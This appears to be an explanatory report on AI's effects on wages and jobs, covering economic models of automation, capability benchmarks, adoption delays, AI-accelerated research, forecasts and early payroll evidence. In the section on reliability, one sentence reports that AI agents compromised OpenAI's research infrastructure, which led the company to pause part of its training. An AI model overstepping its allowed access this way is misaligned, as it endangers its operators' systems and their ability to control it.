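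Counting AI agents avoids the comparison with brains. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open models. Even 171 million is small compared with the world's workforce, although each agent can work day and night. Compute for the strongest AI will probably remain scarce for at least a few years, and employers may first use it where it earns the most.

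### Why the last 1% of tasks matters so much

The compute limit on wages applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work. Wages could be extremely high just before that, which is why they rise tenfold before they crash in the Epoch AI model that 80,000 Hours cites.

Some arithmetic shows how much a remaining 1% of tasks can matter. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 1% while output per worker grows 1,000-fold:

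wage before = 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

wage after = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

The wage rises about 17-fold, even though workers now receive only 1% of the economy's income. Someone who started on $30 an hour would earn about $500. As long as the labour share stays at 1%, every further doubling of output also doubles the wage. Once AI can do the last 1% of tasks, the wage can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. If an hour of the work takes 20 chip-hours at $2 each, the wage drops from $500 to $40. After that, a doubling of output halves the labour share without changing the wage.

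Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes production as a set of complementary tasks. In its model, "digital workers" join people in the tasks AI can do, while people alone do the rest. The tasks left to people limit the output of the whole economy, so they become more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful. When no such tasks remain, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour.

The tenfold rise also depends on how easily people can change jobs. *GATE* has two extreme settings. In one, workers move smoothly from automated tasks to those that remain. In the other, they can do only one task and leave the workforce for good when AI takes it over. When 1% of tasks remain, everyone can earn very high wages only if everyone can learn those tasks. If those tasks were surgery and diplomacy, a few people would become rich and most would gain nothing.

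The exact figures deserve little weight. *GATE* doesn't model wages directly, and the chart that 80,000 Hours reproduces shows how much an extra worker would add to output. Epoch AI warns that the model's results depend on its assumptions and that its numerical predictions are unreliable. In the post announcing the model, *GATE* (2025), it acknowledges that with the default settings the world immediately devotes 20% of its output to developing AI, which is unrealistic. The rise and fall in wages is more credible, because simpler models produce it too.

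#### The race between automation and machines

Korinek and Suh's model shows when the last 1% protects wages. They divide work into small tasks and rank these by how much computation each requires. Machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, as in *GATE*.

The table uses their production formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity and the numbers of machines are illustrative. Each figure is the wage as a multiple of the wage with no machines.

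| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines can do the work of 9 workforces | Machines can do the work of 99 workforces | Machines can do the work of 9,999 workforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 30 | 98 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 2,550 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between 99% and 100% automation is as large as 80,000 Hours claims only in the last column. In the other two, wages have already collapsed at 99%. When machines can do the work of 9 workforces, people provide a tenth of the economy's total capacity for work. If only 1% of tasks require people, most people have to look for work that machines can also do, and competition with machines sets everyone's wage. Human labour stays scarce only while people's share of total capacity is smaller than the share of tasks that require them.

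*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation displaces people from some tasks, while new machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can fall even if AI is never able to do every task, as long as the number of tasks it can do grows faster than the economy builds machines to do them.

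Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for automation. In the first, automation takes over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks, and wages rise forever. In the second and third, machines become able to do every task within 20 years and within 5 years respectively, and wages collapse as the economy approaches that point. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

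The fourth version fits neither assumption about AI well. People remain necessary throughout, as under the limited-technology assumption, yet someone could spend much of a career waiting for wages to recover. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn ever more while most people's labour loses its value, a split that may not be visible at all in the average wage.

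### Gradual and sudden falls in pay

How quickly a worker's pay reaches the compute limit depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo compares two extremes.

At one extreme, AI can already do the work but compute is scarce. Suppose a chip-hour costs $10 and it takes 20 chip-hours to reproduce an hour of someone's work. Automating that hour costs $200, so an employer who pays the person $40 has no reason to do it. As compute becomes more plentiful, the cost of automation falls until it meets the wage, and the wage then moves smoothly with the price of compute. AI takes over each person's least compute-intensive tasks first. Pay dips for a while as people leave those tasks, but total wages in the economy rise throughout.

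At the other extreme, compute is plentiful and only the algorithm is missing. People doing essential work that AI can't yet do may earn far more than the compute limit, because only they can do it. When researchers find the algorithm, firms adopt it at once. In the example of the last 1% of tasks, the wage would fall straight from $500 to $40. When AI takes over only some of a person's tasks, their pay can jump up or down, depending on how much the economy gains. But pay always drops when AI takes over the last task that only people with that skill could do.

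In the first case, a worker would have some warning, because the cost of using AI would approach their wage over several years. In the second, rising pay would not mean a worker's job was safe, because the highest salaries might go to people whose work AI companies were trying hardest to automate.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since some tasks need more compute and others need better algorithms. Compute is currently scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. This scarcity makes gradual change more likely for work that AI can already do, but it doesn't help people whose main protection is that AI can't yet do their job. The prediction that total wages rise smoothly when compute is scarce also depends on other assumptions, including that all work is bottleneck work and that more compute in one part of the economy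 makes labour elsewhere more valuable.

### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. This seems to contradict models in which wages collapse.

In his proof, a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces things the way people did before. With constant returns to scale, they produce as much per person as they used to. A competitive economy already arranges its resources to get the most output, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they produce inside it.

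The result limits how far wages can fall in the chip-hour example. Suppose that before AI an hour of work produced $30 of goods on average, and that an hour of any kind of work takes 20 chip-hours to reproduce. Then 20 chip-hours can produce the same $30 of goods, so a chip-hour is worth at least $1.50. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 5 chip-hours, each is worth at least $6. Either way, the average wage can't fall below $30. Wages could fall to $10 in one occupation, but not in all of them.

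Restrepo's disagreement with Korinek and Suh comes partly from using a different starting point. Restrepo compares wages under full automation with wages in an economy with no compute. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation is 1, the same as in the first row, where there are no machines. Nobody is worse off by that comparison, but workers who had been earning 30 or 2,550 times as much have lost nearly all of their wages.

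Today's workers already benefit from machines, so they resemble the middle rows more than the first. Thompson and colleagues also object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers. Restrepo's result therefore offers little reassurance to someone with a good salary in 2026. It only rules out wages below those in a world without computers, and wages in that world could be far lower than current pay.

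#### Land and energy

The proof also requires that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. If production also needs land, people in the zone without AI have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. A farm that once supported a family might be worth more as a site for a data centre, and the family would have to pay a rent based on that higher value.

Barnett builds his argument for wages below subsistence on such resources. He uses the formula

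Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI workers, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1 and land is fixed, so if labour and capital grow by the same factor, output grows by less and the wage falls.

The size of the fall depends on how much land matters. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5), and technology has to double productivity to make up for it. If AI workers multiply 1,000-fold while the number of factories and roads stays the same, the wage falls by 94% (1,000^−0.4 ≈ 0.06), and productivity has to rise about 16-fold. So the more immediate danger to wages may be that AI spreads faster than physical capital. Barnett points out that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling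 the US railway network would be a huge undertaking.

He thinks AI could also raise wages by helping to build factories and speeding up research, and that wages might well keep rising for many years after AGI arrives. His pessimism is mainly about the long run, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

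When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers need energy and hardware instead of food, and if running them costs less than keeping a person alive, competition could push wages below subsistence. Barnett stresses that this is a prediction about wages and that people could live on other income.

Korinek and Suh reach a milder version of the same conclusion. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, growth eventually stops and the outlook for wages worsens. When they let automation speed up innovation, wages and all other incomes rise.

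Restrepo replies that AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from labour and such resources would still rise. That rise would help only people who own some of those resources. A tenant with no savings gains nothing when land values rise, and may pay more rent.

The disagreement about subsistence is therefore mostly about whether AI can find or save land, energy and materials faster than its own growth uses them up. Wages have risen with earlier technology for two centuries despite a fixed amount of land, which is encouraging, but the number of workers never grew 1,000-fold in a few decades. A fall below subsistence soon after AGI is possible in the models, but it looks less likely than a long period of high output and uneven wages.

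### If compute grows slowly or physical work stays expensive

Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, but Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will grow fast enough. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from hardware efficiency. But algorithms also have theoretical limits. If both kinds of progress stopped, doubling compute would double its cost, and a lot of automation that was technically possible might never be profitable.

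Recent figures for AI are more favourable to Restrepo. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson co-wrote, finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. That is much faster than the yearly halving of costs in the computer-vision estimate that Thompson cited against Restrepo. However, installing AI in a workplace involves other costs, and the paper adds that much of the progress at the frontier has come from more expensive models. When a task is first automated, using AI may therefore cost more than employing a person.

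Physical work could take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* divides the economy equally between cognitive and physical tasks. In its model, reproducing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and compute grows by 22% a year. AI takes over the cognitive half after about 12 years, and the labour share falls from 100% to 50%. It stays there until about year 92, when there is enough compute for the physical half, and then drops to zero.

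Eighty years would be long enough for two careers, but the dates depend heavily on the example's assumptions. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip sales, the physical half would last about 20 years instead of 92. The example also assumes only half a million full-time workers, and its figure for the world's compute per year appears to be an estimate of compute per second. It shows that physical tasks that need a lot of compute can delay the fall in the labour share, but it can't be used to estimate the length of the delay.

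A shortage of robots could have a similar effect for a time. Growiec and colleagues suggest that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, which would benefit manual workers in the meantime. But people who lost office jobs would probably compete for manual ones, so an electrician's pay would depend partly on how hard it was to become an electrician.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether output would double whenever all work doubled. As people get richer, their spending tends to shift toward things like health care, education and entertainment. They may have enough of some goods, or want others mainly because few people can have them. Some people might also want to keep working because they find it fulfilling. Demand for services could keep wages up if people insisted on a human provider, even when machines can do everything.

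Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that is kept for people even though machines could do it, and give priests and judges as examples. They find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough of this work. In their basic model, the reserved share of tasks must be larger than people's share of the economy's total capacity for work. More than 10% of tasks would have to be reserved if machines could do nine times as much work as the human workforce, but just over 1% would be enough if they could do 99 times as much. A small reserved sector could therefore support high wages in a very rich economy, provided that demand for its services kept growing and most people could learn to do the work.

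## What AI can do now and what slows its use at work

The compute limit on wages applies only to work that AI can do. As of late 2026, this includes many computer tasks that take an expert a day or more. But AI does best on well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to check, and worse on tasks that require deciding what is worth doing. Even where AI is good enough, firms need time to adopt it.

### Tests on realistic work

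OpenAI created the GDPval test to measure how well AI does the everyday work of professionals. Tawil explains that OpenAI's economists chose 44 occupations that contribute heavily to US output and identified the tasks that take up the most time in them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned these into 1,320 test tasks, which took about seven hours each. Expert judges compare an AI system's work with a person's. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than the person's in 83% of cases. Stronger models have come out since.

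This doesn't mean AI can do 83% of anyone's job, because the tasks come with clear instructions, whereas most professionals spend part of their day finding out what a client wants. The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures were. A report that is slightly duller than the human version and a report that invents a figure both count as losses.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields like architecture, video and game design. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for only 2.5% of them. Around the same time, the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals on almost half the tasks. Both figures predate the models of late 2026, but the gap between them suggests that a whole project can be much harder for AI than a well-specified piece of one.

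METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

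In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR then added much longer tasks to its test because the best models could do almost all the old ones. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

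At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the first half of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, errors in measuring how long people take could move this date by only about four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that such errors could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but barely affect the doubling time.

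The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can mark. The people timed on them also had little background knowledge of each project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the company's systems might do the same work much faster. METR therefore warns that even a horizon of eight hours would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

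Such differences might not protect workers for long. If AI's horizon in another occupation were 100 times shorter but grew at the same rate, AI would be only about two years behind in that occupation. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields. The dispute between the two assumptions is therefore partly about whether work with no clear right answer follows the same trend, and METR doesn't yet have good enough measurements to tell.

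### What happens on real tasks at OpenAI

AI companies give their own agents a lot of real work, which is a harder test than a set of clean tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks its researchers delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
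|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is rapid progress in seven months, although researchers also changed which tasks they handed over and may have become better at choosing suitable ones. But METR's tests suggest that the best models succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly 40 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents did about as well only on tasks of two to four hours. Part of this gap could come from OpenAI's stricter condition that nobody steps in, or from its use of several models. The gap could also mean that the messiness of real work makes a task ten times harder for AI.

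Success also depended on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

For an employer, the difference between 25% and 79% is larger than it looks. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking an AI system's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt is useless. The expected human time is then

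hours = 1 + (1 − success rate) × 4

| Success rate | Human hours per task |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 46% | 3.2 |
| 79% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1.2 |

The AI saves no time at 25% and more than half the time at 79%. At 95%, nearly all the remaining human work is checking, so a better model saves little more unless people can trust it enough to check less. The calculation ignores the cost of the AI. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay.

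In practice, people also step in before many attempts fail. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

Work that passes a test isn't always usable either. When METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects, they often wrote code that worked but needed changes before anyone could use it, because of poor test coverage, formatting or quality. The agents were early-2025 models, so the result is better evidence about automatic scoring than about current ability.

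### Why reliability matters more than the average score

A person who completes 95% of tasks correctly is useful if colleagues know which 5% to give to someone else. If the errors are unpredictable, someone has to check everything. An agent that does 20 tasks a day and gets each one right 95% of the time will finish only 36% of days without a mistake (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Narayanan's group at Princeton tried to measure this difference. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes 10 to 12 measures in four groups:

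- Consistency: whether an agent that succeeds at a task once succeeds every time.
- Robustness: whether it still works when its environment changes slightly.
- Calibration: whether it can tell afterwards if it did the task correctly.
- Operational safety: whether people can recover from its failures, unlike, say, the deletion of a company's live database.

The researchers used two benchmarks to test models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. On this view, a general agent might draft contracts for a lawyer to check, or sort a shop's customer feedback by itself, but it should not send out contracts unsupervised.

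METR's figures are more encouraging. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks it always completes could safely automate them. METR also finds that horizons at 80% reliability grow at much the same rate as those at 50%, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It hasn't measured horizons at 99%, which would require many more tasks.

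Both findings could be right. An agent may become very dependable at ten-minute tasks while its users start giving it ten-hour tasks, on which it still fails unpredictably. If so, unreliability will slow automation most in jobs where a mistake on even a short task has serious consequences, and less where a colleague or customer can easily correct mistakes.

AI companies face the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. More capable agents can cause more serious damage, so they may have to become more reliable just to keep the expected damage from failures from rising.

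### Work with no clear right answer

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check millions of attempts. It is harder to apply when success takes years to appear or when experts disagree about what success is, as with choosing a research direction.

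METR's latest tests include work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its staff then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is improving at this work too, though it is hard to say how fast.

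Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors ran a more detailed experiment. They found two groups of AI researchers with unpublished papers and gave AI agents the same research questions, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The two groups, who had spent months thinking about the same problems, judged the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

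AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

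Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that AI had written both, and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and they invited collaborators who disagreed with them. Some of the failures look fixable. Spending the whole budget and obeying a page limit don't require exceptional intelligence, and better software around the model might solve both problems.

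The line between the two kinds of work is also less clear than it sounds. In his keynote, Narayanan gave creativity as the main example of a task nobody can check, and said AI seemed nowhere close to the great "eureka moments" of science. A few months later, in October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A computer can check a proof, but finding one may take a new idea. AI might therefore learn to be creative wherever someone can recognise a good result, even if nobody can say in advance how to produce it.

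This leaves work where people can't easily recognise a good result, or must wait years to see one. Much of management, policy and care is like this. Human beginners also struggle to learn from such slow and ambiguous feedback, so it is unclear how much of people's advantage over AI depends on long experience.

### Physical work

None of these tests measures whether a robot can rewire a house or lift a patient, so high scores on them support the general-competitor assumption only for computer work. Tawil lists the difficulty of putting AI into robots among the obstacles to full automation and expects construction and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future.

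Robots are also harder to deploy widely than software. Once a model can draft a contract, its owner can run thousands of copies wherever there are chips. A robot that can fit a boiler would still need factories to build it, people to maintain it and a way to get it into each building. Its mistakes could injure someone, so reliability matters more than in most office work. Developers also can't train it on millions of real boilers as easily as they can train a coding model on programs, although simulations may help.

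Someone choosing between two occupations could therefore reasonably expect AI to take longer to affect one with varied physical work than one done entirely on a screen. How much longer is a guess, since AI that speeds up engineering could also speed up robotics.

### Why factories took 40 years to use electricity well

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through a central shaft, belts and gears. When electric power arrived, owners at first replaced only the engine, with disappointing results. Larger gains came from powering each machine directly, because machines could then stand wherever the work required instead of near the shaft. In Narayanan's account, it took 40 years to develop factories organised around the assembly line, with new ways to train, hire and dismiss workers and new labour laws.

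He expects AI to follow the same course. Companies build better models, turn them into products and find early users fairly quickly. Organisations then change their structure much more slowly, and he thinks this change has hardly begun, even in software engineering. Firms also have to connect AI to old systems and give it knowledge that exists only in employees' heads. Regulation prohibits some uses, often for good reasons.

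Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers want, planning, testing and taking responsibility for what the company releases. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, a project would finish only 1.5 times as fast unless the company changed how it did the other two thirds.

The comparison with electricity is a reason to expect a delay, but not one of any particular length. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, and buildings designed for steam power lasted for decades. If the main obstacle is the expense of replacing buildings, AI should spread faster than electricity did, because most offices can install it over the internet. If the obstacle is managers' habits, the law or disputes over who is responsible for errors, the history of electricity may be a better guide.

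### When AI can help with its own adoption

People who expect fast adoption reply that a capable AI agent, unlike an electric motor, could take an existing worker's place. Tawil reports the idea of "drop-in remote workers" that use the same email, documents and software as people. A firm already knows how to instruct a remote employee and review the results, so it might not need a new layout, at least at first. Agents can also work day and night, often for less than a person's wage.

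Some evidence suggests that AI can be useful without much reorganisation. Tawil cites a randomised trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, published in March 2025, in which individual employees with AI did as well at product innovation as teams without it. The employees kept working on the company's actual problems. But the trial only shows that AI can help with one kind of task, which is much less than replacing an employee for a year.

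AI can also reduce the work of adopting AI. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked coding agents instead, and one team ended its sessions. Old research software is also often a tedious obstacle to using new tools. In a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, agents updated such software and made it faster. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, much of the human work then moved to verifying the results.

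OpenAI's own researchers have adopted coding agents extremely quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth a day, and by October $2,400. But unlike staff at a hospital or local council, these researchers know more about AI than almost anyone else, work mostly on computers and belong to a company that wants to automate their work.

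Competition could speed up adoption where new firms can enter easily. A new accountancy firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and older firms may lose customers before they finish reorganising. That pressure is weaker in professions that require a licence or where clients stay with someone they trust. Adoption could therefore take a few years in some industries and several decades in others, so a single estimate of how fast AI will spread is of little use to someone choosing a career.

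### AI research done by AI

All these obstacles might disappear sooner if AI speeds up AI research, because each generation of models would help build a better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some of the strongest evidence that it has begun comes from AI companies, which know the most but have commercial reasons to present it favourably.

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

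METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company's internal data, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

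These figures surprised many experts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the conclusions follow from that evidence.

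By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed within weeks, or AI may have become an important part of Google's progress without making that progress faster overall.

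#### How much the remaining human work slows research

Narayanan and Kapoor's group uses a principle called Amdahl's law to argue that partial automation may speed up research only a little. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does its part of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast when that part is half the work, nine times as fast when it is 90%, and 50 times as fast when it is 99%. The law is therefore reassuring only while a large share of the work can't be automated. It also treats that share as fixed, but the share seems to be shrinking, judging by figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

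OpenAI also names computing capacity as a limit on research, and this limit may become more important as agents do more of the work. Producing ideas faster is less useful if testing each one means waiting for computing capacity.

#### Whether a laboratory milestone could end work

Narayanan argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none implies any of the others. A company might announce that AI had built its own successor when the system had only tried many small changes and kept those that worked. Regulation, old computer systems and customers' distrust would still slow the use of even a much better model.

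He is probably right that work won't end on the day of an announcement, but his argument is weaker as a reason to expect decades of safety. He lists reliability among the obstacles that laboratories won't remove, yet better training could plausibly improve it, as he hopes it will. A system that learned a company's unwritten rules by watching its staff would reduce another obstacle on his list. He also says his framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks past trends. Someone who thinks such a break is likely within five years can accept most of his account of electricity and still expect a much shorter delay.

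### Forecasts and their record

The latest forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of Google DeepMind, predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026; Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict when AI research will be automated. Narayanan and his colleagues focus more on AI's economic effects.

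| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | July 2026 | AI transforms the economy gradually, over a couple of decades |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | November 2026 | Abilities keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change sets the pace of their effects |
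| Legg | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. For example, Legg's minimal AGI might arrive in 2027 while Narayanan's slow reorganisation still takes until the 2040s. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. It was also made in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence. Before that assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029. The forecast changed a lot after one report, so it could change back after another.

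Past forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Skilled general forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

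This record is a good reason to give company leaders' forecasts of AI's abilities more weight than many people do, even though those leaders have an interest in attracting investment. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on work, because FrontierMath consists of the kind of checkable problems at which AI improves fastest, and 18 months is too short to test a prediction about how work will be reorganised over decades.

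Todd's scoring includes revenue, which reflects actual use more closely than his other figures. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count they reached $100 billion in July. Customers evidently adopted AI faster than the forecasters expected. Yet $100 billion is less than 1% of what US employers spend on pay and benefits in a year. Revenue could also be a poor measure of how much human work AI replaces, because an agent that does an hour's work for a few cents adds almost nothing to revenue.

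## What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The steady employment totals in 2026 are consistent with both assumptions. If AI is a limited technology, some tasks lose value, others gain it, and total employment may change little. If AI will become a general competitor, it has so far automated only part of most jobs, and in some models wages rise steeply at that stage before they collapse. Job losses in one group don't prove that AI will become a general competitor, since earlier machines also took work from particular groups.

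Both assumptions predict losses in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it. Today's data can show who is losing out and how quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how far automation will eventually go.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm is the employment gap mentioned earlier, found in US payroll records, between people aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the gap at 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), and a new version from August 2026 put it at 19% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

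The three Stanford economists use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do, according to an earlier study, and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

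The 16% and 19% figures aren't directly comparable, because only the earlier one was adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Base pay in exposed occupations has changed little relative to other occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid work.

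The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Where people mostly worked together with AI, employment among workers in their forties grew slightly faster.
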